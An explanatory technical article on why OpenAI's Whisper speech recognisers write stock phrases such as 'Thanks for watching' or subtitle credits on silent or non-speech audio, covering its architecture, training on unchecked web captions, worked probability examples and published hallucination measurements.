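# Why Whisper and similar speech recognisers write video sign-offs when the audio is silent

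## How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper is a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI first released in September 2022. It turns a recording into a written transcript. When the recording contains only silence, music or background noise, the transcript should be empty, but Whisper often returns a fluent sentence, which in English is often "Thanks for watching". Users in *Whisper API hallucinating on empty sections*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, report that line and a subtitle credit to the community of Amara.org, a captioning site. In *The Sound of Silence*, Healy (2025) relays a complaint that complete silence in Arabic always comes out as a translator's credit, "Translation by Nancy Qunqar", and another user's report of a German subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF.

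The usual explanation starts with Whisper's training data, which consists of audio from the internet paired with its captions. Some of those captions probably put words where the audio had no speech. The part of Whisper that writes the text also favours likely continuations, so when the audio contains little useful information, it produces sentences that were common in training. OpenAI has documented the model's design and training procedure but has never published the training data, so the claim about captions needs other evidence.

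### From a recording to 1,500 lists of numbers

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper by Radford, Kim and colleagues that introduced Whisper, describes most of how a recording is processed. If the recording is four seconds of an empty room, made at 48,000 samples per second, the software first resamples it to 16,000 samples per second, the rate Whisper expects, which leaves 64,000 numbers.

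Whisper's input must also be exactly thirty seconds long. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and the software to run them, explains in its tutorial *Fine-Tune Whisper For Multilingual ASR with 🤗 Transformers* (2022) that the software adds zeros to the end of a shorter clip until it reaches that length. A run of zeros in an audio signal is silence, so the 416,000 zeros added to the empty-room clip make 26 of its 30 seconds digital silence.

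The software transcribes a longer recording one window at a time, using the caption times the model predicts to set how far the window moves. A long enough pause in a meeting therefore gives the model a window with no speech, even if people talk throughout the rest of the recording.

Next the software converts the window into a spectrogram, a grid showing the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. The software measures 25 milliseconds of sound at a time and steps forward by 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 columns for 30 seconds. The original models use 80 bands, spaced to approximate human hearing. The zeros at the end of the clip become a uniform area.

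The encoder, the first of Whisper's two neural networks, turns this grid into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the sound around each moment. One of its early layers halves the number of time steps, so the output is 1,500 lists (a figure also given in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*), each standing for about 20 milliseconds. The encoder produces 1,500 lists whether the window contains speech or silence. Most audio models take an extra input, an attention mask, which marks the padding so that the network skips it. Whisper has no such mask, or any other input that marks a window as empty. Hugging Face notes that the model has to infer from the signal itself which stretches to ignore.

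### The decoder and its control tokens

The second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a control symbol. At each step the decoder uses the encoder's features and the tokens already written to compute a probability for every token in a vocabulary of roughly 52,000. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the decoder again, until it picks an end token or the text reaches the limit of 448 tokens.

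A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue from what is already there, so Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". In some of the training examples, they also supplied the transcript of the preceding audio, hoping the model would learn to use that context to resolve ambiguous sound. But the decoder has no separate mode for sound without words, so it computes probabilities for the next token there too.

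OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3*, the documentation page for one of the later models, offers the hypothesis that the models invent text because they combine predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, a preprint from the Malaysian company Scicom, Zolkepli (2026) states as fact that "the prior takes over" where the acoustic evidence is weak or absent. The prior is what the decoder expects the text to be before it takes any sound into account.

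Before the text come the control tokens, in a set order:

1. a start token;
2. a token for the language (there are 99), or the no-speech token if the segment contains no speech;
3. a token for the task, which is either to transcribe or to translate into English;
4. a token for "no timestamps", if the transcript is to go without them (otherwise a start time comes before each caption and an end time after it, to the nearest 20 milliseconds);
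5. the text;
6. an end token.

During training the model gets a target, meaning the sequence it should have produced. The two kinds of target look like this, following the diagram in Radford and colleagues' paper:

| Position | Someone says "The quick brown fox" | Only background music |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | start |
| 2 | English | no speech |
| 3 | transcribe | end |
| 4 | 0.0 seconds | |
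| 5 | The quick brown fox | |
| 6 | end time of the caption | |
| 7 | end | |

Whisper does have a no-speech token, so Zolkepli's remark that "Silence is not a token it can emit" is slightly overstated. But that token belongs in the second position, and if the user names the language in advance, a language token goes there instead. To return an empty transcript, Whisper must then write the end token before any text. The default settings in Hugging Face's documentation prevent this, because they list the end token among those the decoder may not write first. Software can still check the no-speech token's probability against a threshold, but Radford and colleagues found that this probability alone was not enough to identify a segment without speech.

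### Learning from captions that nobody checked

Whisper learned all of this, control tokens included, by next-token prediction. At each position in a training caption, the decoder receives the audio features and the correct tokens up to that point, and computes its probabilities for the next one. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that does come next in the caption, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. If the model gave the token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then nudges the numbers inside both networks in whatever direction would have made the penalty smaller. For audio *x* and a caption of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the total is

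loss = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Radford and colleagues count every token in this sum except the text carried over from earlier audio. The correct token is always the one in the caption, whether or not anyone in the recording said it.

In ordinary supervised training, people listen to each recording and write down or check what it contains. This is slow, and the resulting collections are small. Radford and colleagues cite one that merged seven existing datasets and came to 5,140 hours. They instead used weak supervision, which means training on labels that already exist. They gathered audio from the internet that already had a transcript, cut it into thirty-second segments, and paired each segment with the part of the transcript that fell within it. Automated filters and some manual inspection removed some of the bad transcripts,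 but nobody checked each transcript against its audio. The result was 680,000 hours, or more than 77 years of continuous audio. Of that, 117,000 hours are in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours pair non-English speech with English translations.

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model trained further on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English. Both got 2.7% of the words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. Averaged over a wider set of English recordings, including meetings and telephone calls, wav2vec 2.0 got 29.3% wrong and Whisper 12.8%. The unchecked captions that made Whisper good at messy audio may also have taught it to write sign-offs when the audio is silent.

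Radford and colleagues report that, during development, Whisper tended to write down plausible but almost always incorrect names for the people speaking. Many captions in the training data name the speaker, but thirty seconds of audio rarely includes enough information to identify them, so the model learned to supply a likely name. OpenAI removed the habit by briefly training the models on transcripts without speaker names. This is not direct evidence about silence, but it does show that Whisper can learn from captions to write words that are not in the audio, and that training on different data can correct this.

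### The versions

The first release came in several sizes, from 39 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the networks) to 1,550 million. OpenAI has since released three more versions of the largest model, and Zolkepli tests these three.

| Version | Parameters | Decoder layers | Frequency bands | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 1,550 million | 32 | 80 | the original data, for 2.5 times as many passes |
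| large-v3 | 1,550 million | 32 | 128 | 1 million hours with found captions, 4 million hours with transcripts written by large-v2 |
| turbo | 809 million | 4 | 128 | a cut-down large-v3, trained further |

OpenAI released large-v3 in November 2023. For four-fifths of its training audio, the target transcripts were pseudo-labels, meaning that an earlier Whisper model, large-v2, had generated them. If large-v2 invented a sentence over a silent stretch, large-v3 could have been trained to reproduce it. OpenAI's documentation does not mention any filter against this.

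Turbo followed in October 2024. OpenAI says it runs eight times faster than the large model, as Willison reports in *Whisper large-v3-turbo model*. According to OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, the speed comes from cutting the decoder from 32 layers to four, with a small loss of quality. The encoder kept its full depth. Comparing the two models might therefore help show whether the decoder causes the sign-offs, but turbo also had an extra round of training, so decoder depth is not the only difference between them.

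### What researchers count

A hallucination is text in a transcript that corresponds to nothing anyone said in the audio, such as a sentence written during a pause. Mishearing "fox" as "box" is an ordinary recognition error, not a hallucination. If a clip contains no speech, any text in its transcript is a hallucination. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) fed Whisper many types of sound and found a set of hallucinations that appeared frequently. These recurring texts are stock phrases, and "Thanks for watching" is the best-known example.

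Looping is a different failure, in which the model repeats a word or phrase many times. Zolkepli treats six or more copies of a token in a row as a sign of looping. He also built 1,440 clips in which a sound unit repeats a set number of times, and compared that number with the repeats in the transcript. The two numbers mostly matched for large-v3. In the worst 5% of clips for turbo, the transcript had at least 18 times as many repeats as the audio.

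The standard measure of accuracy in speech recognition is the word error rate: the number of wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "the quick brown fox" and the model writes "the quick brown box jumps", there is one wrong word and one added word against four spoken ones, so the rate is 50%. (For languages such as Chinese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words, researchers count characters instead and report a character error rate.)

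Word error rate cannot be calculated for a silent clip alone. If Whisper writes "Thanks for watching", it has added three words to a correct transcript that has none, and three divided by zero is undefined. Including the clip in a larger test gives a number but hides the problem. In an hour of conversation with 9,000 words, the three invented words raise the word error rate by about 0.03 of a percentage point. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore uses the hallucination rate, which is the share of speechless clips for which Whisper produces any text.

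The rate at which Whisper writes text for audio without speech depends on what counts as text. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet space. It wrote words on 26 of them (61.9%). On the other 16 it still wrote something, even if only a full stop, so the rate for any output is 100%. The default ban on starting with the end token might explain some of those full stops, but Zolkepli does not examine this. He also ran the models without the retries that OpenAI's own procedure makes when a transcript looks doubtful, so users of that software may get different rates. A low rate alone does not show that a recogniser works well, since a program that never wrote anything would score zero.

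## How captions on silent audio can teach a model to write a sentence

Whisper's training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each caption accompanied each kind of sound. So if people often captioned silence with the same line, that line becomes a likely output when the audio is silent.

### From penalties to frequencies

Suppose 100 training segments contain identical digital silence. In this invented case, 80 have an empty transcript and 20 have "Thanks for watching". Because the input is always the same, the model has to give the same probabilities every time. If it gives the empty transcript 99% and the sign-off 1%, the penalty is tiny on 80 segments but large on the other 20, and it averages 0.93. An even split averages 0.69. The average is lowest, at 0.50, when the model gives 80% and 20%, which are the actual shares.

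The same holds for any number of captions. Let *f* be the share of the segments that carry a given caption, and *q* the probability that the model gives it. Summing over all the captions,

average loss = −Σ *f* log *q*

The loss for any *q* exceeds the loss for *q* = *f* by Σ *f* log(*f*/*q*), which is zero when *q* and *f* match for every caption and positive otherwise.

The decoder writes tokens, not whole captions, but the probability of a caption is just the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

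p(Thanks for watching | silence) = p(Thanks | silence) × p(for | silence, Thanks) × p(watching | silence, Thanks for)

Training moves each factor towards the corresponding frequency in the training data. If nearly every caption over silence that began with "Thanks" continued with "for watching", the second and third factors will be close to 1, and the model will almost always complete the sentence once it has written "Thanks".

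Real silent segments differ in their background noise, such as a fan or mains hum, so Whisper has to generalise across similar sounds, and its probabilities only approximate the shares. Radford and colleagues trained the original models for between two and three passes over the data. With so few passes, a caption that appeared on a single silent segment probably has little effect on the model, but a line that recurs on thousands of videos could have a strong one. This would explain why so many hallucinations are stock phrases.

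### How a caption ends up on silence

The times in the caption file determined which words went with each thirty-second segment of audio. If a video ends with ten seconds of music and the uploader captions it "Thanks for watching!" without saying the words, the last segment pairs music with a sign-off. A caption file that runs twenty seconds late would have a similar effect wherever the speaker pauses.

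Healy quotes a GitHub commenter, KillerX, who suggests more specifically that subtitlers often add a copyright notice at the end of their subtitles, where the video has only music, applause or silence. Without evidence from the training files, KillerX inferred this from the outputs and from a belief that Whisper learned partly from YouTube.

OpenAI's filters could easily have missed such lines. Radford and colleagues describe rules for detecting machine-made transcripts, such as text all in capitals or text without a single comma. A credit that a human subtitler typed would pass these rules. They also removed transcripts that nearly duplicated one another, but the transcripts of two films with the same subtitler would share only the credit. They then trained an early model and inspected the sources on which it made the most errors, giving priority to the large ones. One wrong line at the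 end of an otherwise accurate transcript would hardly change a source's error rate.

That inspection found many transcripts that were incomplete or did not match the audio. Radford and colleagues removed the low-quality sources they found this way, but they do not report how much mismatched text remained. The finished dataset still contained some systematic errors. Most of its 9,000 hours of supposed Welsh speech with English translations was actually English speech with English captions, which the language detector had misclassified as Welsh.

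Nobody outside OpenAI can search Whisper's training data, so the closest substitute is a dataset collected in a similar way. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, gathered 3 million hours of English audio and 17 million transcripts from the public internet. They found a "non-trivial number" of transcripts that had nothing to do with the audio, as well as partial and badly timed ones. To filter these out, they compared each uploaded transcript with a machine-made transcript of the same recording and dropped the pairs that differed too much. In a test on about 2 million hours, this removed 54.8% of the data and cut a small model's word error rate from 37.2% to 20.7%.

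The machine transcripts contain errors too, so the 54.8% doesn't measure how many captions were bad. Ngo and colleagues also do not report how many captions sat on segments without speech, which is the number needed to test the theory. Still, the data seem to be a fair substitute for OpenAI's, because a medium-sized model trained on the filtered version got 12.8% of words wrong across 14 tests of short recordings, compared with 12.4% for the Whisper model of the same size.

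### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI had collected 10,000 silent segments in English (all numbers here are invented). Of these, 9,500 have no caption, so their target is the no-speech token followed by the end token. The other 500 have stray captions, 200 of which are "Thanks for watching". If OpenAI had trained on all 10,000, the model would have learned to give the no-speech token a probability of about 95% on silence and the sign-off about 2%.

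OpenAI trained on only a random portion of the segments without speech, which Radford and colleagues say they included "with sub-sampled probability". They give neither the rate nor the reason, but presumably they did not want the model to spend much of its training on silence. If they kept one uncaptioned segment in ten, 950 no-speech targets would remain alongside the same 500 stray captions, and the no-speech share would fall from 95% to about 66%. At a rate of *k*, the share is 9,500*k* / (9,500*k* + 500).

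| Uncaptioned segments kept | No-speech targets | Segments with a stray caption | No-speech share | Sign-off share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 9,500 | 500 | 95.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 500 | 90.5% | 3.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 500 | 65.5% | 13.8% |
| 1 in 20 | 475 | 500 | 48.7% | 20.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 500 | 16.0% | 33.6% |

The no-speech token is still the most likely answer at one in ten, but at one in twenty the English token overtakes it, and a model that always picks the most likely token would start a transcript. The stray captions are the same in every row, so a modest number of bad labels can matter a lot if most of the good ones are missing. This might also be one reason OpenAI found the no-speech probability unreliable on its own.

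The calculation depends on how OpenAI decided that a segment had no speech. The example assumes that it looked for segments without captions, which fits the paper's diagram, where background music is paired with an empty transcript. If OpenAI instead ran a separate speech detector on the audio and thinned out all silent segments, captioned or not, 950 uncaptioned and 50 captioned segments would remain, and the no-speech share would stay at 95%. If it also deleted the captions on those segments, the model would have no stray captions to learn from. Radford and colleagues describe neither step.

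### What changes when the language is already set

The model often can't choose the no-speech token, because a user who specifies English puts the English token where the no-speech token would go.

Koenecke et al. (2024) ran Whisper this way when they measured its hallucinations on recordings of people with and without a language disorder. They set the language to English and changed no other setting.

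In the published format, the English token appears only in front of a transcript. Of the silent segments in the example, then, only the 500 with a stray caption had targets that began this way, and 200 of those were sign-offs:

p(sign-off | silence, English) = 200 / 500 = 40%

The calculation no longer includes the 950 no-speech segments or the sub-sampling rate, so the answer is 40% in every row of the table. A phrase that accompanied 2% of the original silence now has a 40% chance of being written. If the other 300 captions are all different and start with different words, that phrase is by far the most likely output.

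The model should write the end token immediately, but it has had little or no training in doing that after a language token. Training examples of silence with no caption had the end token right after the no-speech token instead.

This step is inferred from the format in the paper. OpenAI has not reported it and, as Ngo and colleagues point out, did not publits training code. There may also be exceptions, because when a caption starts inside a segment and finishes outside it, Whisper's training target includes the caption's start time but not its words. A segment that was silent until such a caption began could therefore have a language token and a start time but no text. In training examples without timestamps, OpenAI cut the audio off before the unfinished caption, which might have left a silent clip with an empty transcript. Radford and colleagues do not explain which control tokens they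 used in that case.

The user's choice of language can't be the whole explanation either. Zolkepli did not set a language, and the OpenAI models still wrote something for every speechless clip in his main test. Whisper can detect the language automatically. If the software considers only the 99 language tokens when it does this, the model would be in the same position as if a user had specified English, but Zolkepli does not test this.

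The phrase the model writes also depends on how the decoder picks tokens. Suppose 210 of the other 300 captions begin "Subtitles by", each followed by a different name. "Subtitles" then has a 42% chance of being the first word, against 40% for "Thanks". Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, would start a subtitle credit, even though each complete credit has a probability of only 0.2%. Beam search keeps several candidate sentences, so it could still choose the sign-off, which has a probability of 40%.

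*Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) offers the simpler hypothesis that Whisper had too few training examples with neither speech nor a transcript. The Swedish team added 100 hours of such examples to its own training data. In the worked example, adding silent segments that end after the no-speech token would raise the no-speech share but leave the 40% unchanged, because none of those segments contains a language token. Zolkepli's training data addresses this by giving each blank clip a language token followed by an empty transcript. He counts the penalty only on the text and the end token, so the model is trained to stop after the language token, where the original format gave it little practice.

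### Smaller languages and second-hand transcripts

If the language token works this way, the sentence should change with the language even when the audio stays the same. The users Healy quotes report this pattern, with a Romanian reminder to like and subscribe as well as the Arabic and German credits.

A single translator's name could also make up much of the text captioned over silence in a language with little training data. According to Radford and colleagues, most languages had less than 1,000 hours of training audio, and 1,000 hours is 120,000 thirty-second segments. If one segment in a thousand had a caption over silence (again an invented figure), there would be 120 such captions, and a translator who had signed sixty videos could account for half of them. In a language with a hundred times as much data, the same sixty credits would be among 12,000 captions. OpenAI expects that hallucination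 is likely to be worse in languages with less data, according to *Whisper*, Hugging Face's documentation page for large-v3, but the page gives no measurements.

Large-v2 wrote the transcripts for four-fifths of large-v3's training audio. Suppose large-v2 had learned the 40% sign-off rate from the example, and OpenAI set the language and had it write the most likely sentence for each silent segment. Large-v3 would then have been trained on a sign-off for 100% of that silence. If OpenAI had instead allowed the no-speech token, which had a 66% probability, large-v2 would have output it every time, and the stray captions would have vanished from the new data. This method turns a model's most likely answer into its only answer, so large-v3 could have become more or less prone to sign-offs, depending on how OpenAI handled silent segments.

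### Falling back on common phrases

Whisper might also write sign-offs without ever having learned a link between silence and any particular caption. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a text given a sound to the probability of the sound given the text, shows how:

p(text | sound) = p(sound | text) × p(text) / p(sound)

If a sound fits every possible text equally badly, p(sound | text) is the same for all of them and cancels out of Bayes' rule. This leaves p(text | sound) = p(text), the prior that Zolkepli refers to, so the model writes whatever is common in its training text as a whole. Whisper does not calculate these terms separately, so the formula only describes how it might behave.

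Consistent with this account, Radford and colleagues found that errors of perception, such as confusing similar-sounding words, declined steadily as they made the models larger. Many of the remaining errors, including transcripts unrelated to the audio, seemed to them "decidedly non-human". They attributed these errors partly to the ways language models fail and partly to poor alignment between text and audio, so they did not choose between a fallback on common text and mismatched captions as the cause. They suggested that training a version without a decoder could show how much the decoder contributes.

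The two explanations can give very different probabilities for the same sentence. If 300 out of a million English segments contain only "Thanks for watching", that is 0.03% of all segments, compared with 40% of the captions on silence in the worked example. Typical training text is also much longer, since someone talking at 150 words a minute says about 75 words in a thirty-second segment. A decoder that fell back on typical text, one token at a time, should begin with an ordinary opening such as "So" or "And".

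This does not rule out a sign-off. Since nearly every 75-word transcript is unique, the 300 identical sign-offs could be the most common complete transcript in the million, despite their tiny share, and a search for the most likely whole sentence might find them. The model may also still use some information from the audio. If the audio indicates that there are few words to write, the relevant text is that of segments with few words, many of which probably come from the ends of videos.

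### Padding that resembles the end of a video

In the Hugging Face discussion *Getting quite a bit of "Thank you for watching!" during silence*, FlippFuzz blamed the zeros that the software adds to pad short clips. FlippFuzz was translating a Japanese video into English with large-v2 and found sign-offs in the middle of it. A voice activity detector had split the recording into chunks of uneven length. One was 30.719 seconds long, so FlippFuzz assumed that Whisper would process thirty seconds and then the remaining 0.719. Whisper might treat that second clip, which would be almost all padding, as the end of a video.

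Whisper could plausibly learn this even from correct captions. A video that lasts ten minutes and twelve seconds gives twenty full 30-second segments and one of twelve seconds, which needs eighteen seconds of zeros as padding. If the presenter says "Thanks for watching" in those last twelve seconds, the training example pairs a sign-off with a long run of zeros. The model would learn to associate padding with sign-offs, and would then write one for a short clip in which nobody speaks.

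The evidence in the thread is mixed. FlippFuzz didn't have the problem with the detector switched off, and saw it in both OpenAI's software and a faster reimplementation, faster-whisper. But another participant explained that the default setting extended each chunk into the silence after it. The 30.719-second chunk included 12.5 seconds added this way, so it contained real silence as well as padding. The unwanted lines also had timestamps within the original audio, not the padding, although Whisper predicts those timestamps and they may be wrong. FlippFuzz remained unsure of the cause and deleted the phrase from the output.

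OpenAI's training procedure somewhat weakens the padding explanation. In examples without timestamps, if a caption ran past the end of the segment, OpenAI cut off the audio before that caption. The software must have filled the gap, presumably with zeros, so Whisper's training data would have included padding in the middle of many videos, with no sign-off nearby. But captions usually last only a few seconds, so these gaps would be short. A long run of zeros could still have been a good sign that a video was over.

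Features of the audio other than padding could also signal an ending. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* reports that Whisper often adds a request to subscribe or comment at the end of a transcript. It did so consistently for a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast in Amharic that contained no such request. The end of a broadcast might have closing music, silence and a padded final window together, so this example alone cannot show which of them matters.

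### What each account predicts

All three accounts could be partly right, since a model can learn several associations from the same data, but they lead to different expectations.

| Test | Captions left on silence | Fallback on common phrases | Padding as the end of a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty full seconds of room tone, with no zeros added | stock phrases, much as on a short clip | stock phrases, much as on a short clip | far fewer stock phrases than on a short clip |
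| Speech too muffled to make out | few sign-offs, unless it sounds like silence to the model | the same phrases as on silence | depends on the length of the clip |
| Retraining without the captions on speechless audio | the phrases mostly disappear | the phrases remain | sign-offs that people really spoke remain on padded clips |

Barański and colleagues found that clip length affects the hallucination rate, but *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* attributes this to the way the decoder builds on its own earlier tokens, which has nothing to do with the ends of videos. Clip length is therefore not a clean test of whether captions cause the sign-offs. Retraining tests the cause more directly, because researchers can add wrong captions to a dataset or remove them and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

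People say "Thanks for watching" aloud at the end of videos, so a correct caption will include it. A dataset with no mismatched captions could therefore still teach a model to write that line on silence, either because the line is common or because it occurs alongside padding.

A subtitle credit is different, because hardly anyone reads one aloud. If every caption had matched the speech, "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" would not have appeared in the training text, and a model would almost certainly not produce that name repeatedly on unrelated clips. So whichever account of silence is right, credits like this one must come from captions that did not match the speech.

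A subtitler can put a credit over a theme song or the opening words of an interview, so a credit does not prove that the original audio was silent. If most credits in the training data appeared over silence or music, Whisper should write them there and only rarely in the middle of a conversation. It should also write them in transcripts of ordinary talk if many appeared over speech.

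## What Whisper writes when laboratory clips contain no speech

If Whisper learned its sign-offs from captions attached to silent audio, it should keep producing the same few phrases on clips without speech, whatever those clips sound like. To test this with large-v3, Barański and colleagues first collected 301,317 audio files without speech. They set the language to English and the temperature to zero, so the choice of tokens involved no randomness.

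Before counting, the researchers also removed differences in capitals and punctuation, cut out loops, and discarded any transcript that contained only symbols, so a lone full stop did not count as a hallucination. Words remained in about 121,400 transcripts, or 40.3% of the files.

### A few common phrases and many rare ones

Those transcripts contained 41,231 different texts. Only 1,270 of them appeared more than once, but these made up 67% of all the hallucinations, each appearing about 64 times on average. Two phrases accounted for more than a third. In the table, the shares for those two phrases come from Barański and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from their totals.

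| Text | Different texts | Transcripts (approximate) | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thank you" | 1 | 30,100 | 24.76% |
| "thanks for watching" | 1 | 12,500 | 10.32% |
| other texts that recurred | 1,268 | 38,900 | about 32% |
| texts that appeared once | 39,961 | 40,000 | about 33% |

Whisper transcribed roughly one speechless file in ten as "thank you", and one in 24 as "thanks for watching". These phrases must come largely from what the model learned in training. If it were mistaking particular noises for particular words, a wide range of sounds should produce a wide range of texts, and "thanks for watching" should not appear 12,500 times.

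"Thank you" is weak evidence of where the model learned it, because people say it in lectures, interviews and shops as well as in online videos. "Thanks for watching" is much more specific to videos. The clearest trace of video captions therefore makes up about a tenth of the hallucinations in this experiment, although other recurring texts may add to it. Because the model was told to write English, the experiment was also unlikely to find subtitle credits in other languages, such as Arabic or German.

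The 67% is a rough measure of how much of the output is stock material, and it could be too low because it counts only exact repeats. A sign-off that began "thanks for watching" but had an unusual ending would go into the bottom row of the table. Longer texts are also less likely to recur word for word, because they have more places to differ. Zolkepli merged the outputs that Barański and colleagues had published with other public lists to get 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, then considered 39,476 of them for a further experiment. The 3,882 observed at least twice had a median length of two words. Of the 35,594 observed only once, 27,974 were five words or longer.

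Some of the texts that appeared once may not be hallucinations. One entry in Zolkepli's merged list gives the mileage and engine of a vehicle, which sounds like someone describing a car for sale. Zolkepli treats such entries as fragments of recognised speech. If 1% of the 301,317 files contained unnoticed speech, those 3,000 or so files could account for 7.5% of the texts that appeared once. Unnoticed speech could not account for 12,500 copies of "thanks for watching" unless the people who compiled the collections had missed the same sentence thousands of times.

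### Clip length and padding

Barański and colleagues also measured the hallucination rate at different clip lengths, and the results only partly fit the idea that Whisper treats padding as the end of a video. The rate fell from 52.1% for one-second clips, which the software pads with 29 seconds of zeros, to 11.6% for ten-second clips, which get 20 seconds of padding. But it was 62.3% for thirty-second clips, which have no padding.

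Padding is therefore not necessary for hallucinations, and removing it does not make them rare. These rates cover all hallucinated text, not just sign-offs, so padding might still influence which phrase Whisper writes on a short clip.

Another experiment also makes it less likely that Whisper treats a long run of zeros as the end of a video. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a standard collection of 8,732 recordings of city noise such as drilling, sirens and air conditioners. None of the clips is longer than four seconds, so padding fills at least 26 seconds of every window. If padding had that effect, most of these clips should have produced a sign-off, but Whisper transcribed 55.2% of them as "so".

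None of the accounts predicts that the rate falls and then rises as clips get longer. The captions account does fit the high rate at thirty seconds, because OpenAI cut its training audio into thirty-second segments, and thirty seconds of noise closely resembles a training segment with a stray caption. The high rate at one second may have a different cause. A one-second noise followed by silence roughly resembles a single spoken word, and Whisper may be treating it as one. That would also explain why it transcribed many clips of city noise as "so", but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

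### Silence, music and other sounds

Zolkepli tested three kinds of speechless audio separately. His 42 silent clips combined six levels of room tone with seven durations. He also used 600 pieces from the Free Music Archive and 1,168 clips of other sounds from FSD50K, a collection that people labelled by ear. He checked those labels to make sure none of the 1,168 clips contained a voice.

Large-v3 wrote words on 61.9% of the silent clips, 97.0% of the music and 89.9% of the other sounds. Counting punctuation, it wrote something on every clip. A model trained on video captions might well write more over music than over room tone, because one would expect music under a video's closing titles. But the Free Music Archive does not label which pieces have vocals, so Whisper may have been transcribing real singing on some of them. The 89.9% for other sounds is therefore a safer measure of invented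 text. The figure for silence is the least precise of the three, because there are so few silent clips that each accounts for 2.4 percentage points.

The older large-v2 wrote words more often than large-v3 on all three sets, doing so for 85.7% of silent clips, 98.7% of music clips and 98.8% of clips with other sounds. Large-v3 hallucinated less on these clips even though large-v2 had transcribed most of its training audio, which could have led it to hallucinate more. The improvement may come from the extra training data, the finer frequency bands or the way OpenAI handled silent segments, but Zolkepli's counts cannot separate their effects.

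Turbo, despite its much smaller decoder, wrote words on 59.5%, 96.7% and 80.7% of the three sets. The difference on silence is a single clip. Turbo improved most on the other sounds, but it still wrote words on four out of five of those clips. Most of what makes Whisper write over noise therefore remained after the removal of 28 decoder layers and the retraining that followed.

The sound also affects which words appear. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, the hallucinations that Barański and colleagues collected included applause markers and words imitating animal noises, along with thanks and subtitle-style phrases. In examples from the paper's own tests, Whisper transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog", a car horn as a sentence about a train coming, a jackhammer as "thank you", and frying food as "you".

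In the dog and applause cases, Whisper has recognised something about the audio and described it, which is hard to explain if it ignores the sound and falls back on common phrases. Captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers often describe sounds, so Whisper could have learned to do the same from accurate captions. These descriptions still count as hallucinations here because nobody said them, but they have a different origin from a sign-off produced for a jackhammer clip.

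### Silence or noise added to speech

Most recordings that people transcribe contain some speech, so Barański and colleagues also added silence or non-speech sounds to recordings of speech. This made hallucinations harder to find, because the researchers had to separate invented words from mistranscribed ones.

Stock phrases made up 67.5% of the hallucinations detected with added silence and 21.6% of those detected with added noise. The captions account predicts a difference in this direction. If Whisper were simply falling back on common phrases, it should produce much the same phrases in both cases.

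However, both figures are shares of all hallucinations, so they show that stock phrases dominate when the added sound is silence, but not that noise suppresses them. Suppose silence and noise each led to 27 stock phrases, but silence led to 13 other hallucinations and noise to 98. Stock phrases would then make up 67.5% of hallucinations with silence (27 of 40) and 21.6% with noise (27 of 125), even though both treatments triggered the same number of them.

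Zolkepli provides evidence on windows that are mostly silent but contain a few words. He generated recordings of synthetic voices saying phrases from his list, with 6,267 recordings in 83 languages for testing, and added two seconds of room tone before and after each phrase. Large-v3 recovered the phrase in 69.8% of the original clips and 68.5% of those with room tone. The share of transcripts more than twice as long as the phrase rose only from 0.2% to 0.4%.

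The phrases are usually a couple of words long, and the software pads each clip to thirty seconds, so nearly all of the window was already silent. Even so, Whisper hardly ever added much text after the speaker stopped. This suggests that it is much more likely to invent text when the window contains no speech at all than when a long pause follows some words. Zolkepli's figures probably make large-v3 look better than it is, because he used the same model to decide which synthetic recordings were clear enough to keep. A measure based on transcripts of double length could also miss a short "thank you" added to a longer phrase.

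The consequences are easier to see in recordings of talks, where speech alternates with gaps. In *AURA*, Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested large-v3 on a version of TED-LIUM 3, a collection of TED talks, that kept the segments with an empty reference transcript, which made up 314 of the 1,469 segments. The word error rate was 12.4% over the whole set but 3.8% on the segments with speech, so most of the errors came from text that the model wrote where the reference had none. Shankar and colleagues describe the empty-transcript segments as blank regions between stretches of speech, though a few may contain words that the reference left out.

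Zolkepli also checked whether stock phrases are more common without speech in recordings from outside the laboratory. He had 4,421 clips in which a voice activity detector found no speech, and large-v3 wrote words on virtually all of them. That rate is not informative, since he had collected many of the clips because large-v3 had written words there. The wording is more useful, as in 53.6% of cases large-v3's output exactly matched a phrase from his list, compared with roughly 18% to 22% on clips with speech from the same source. For turbo, the figure on clips without speech was 72.1%.

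His list consists mostly of words and phrases Whisper had already written over non-speech audio, so a high match rate on more such audio is partly expected. Because the list also includes ordinary words such as "so", some of the matches on speech clips are probably correct transcriptions, and the true gap in hallucinated stock phrases could be wider.

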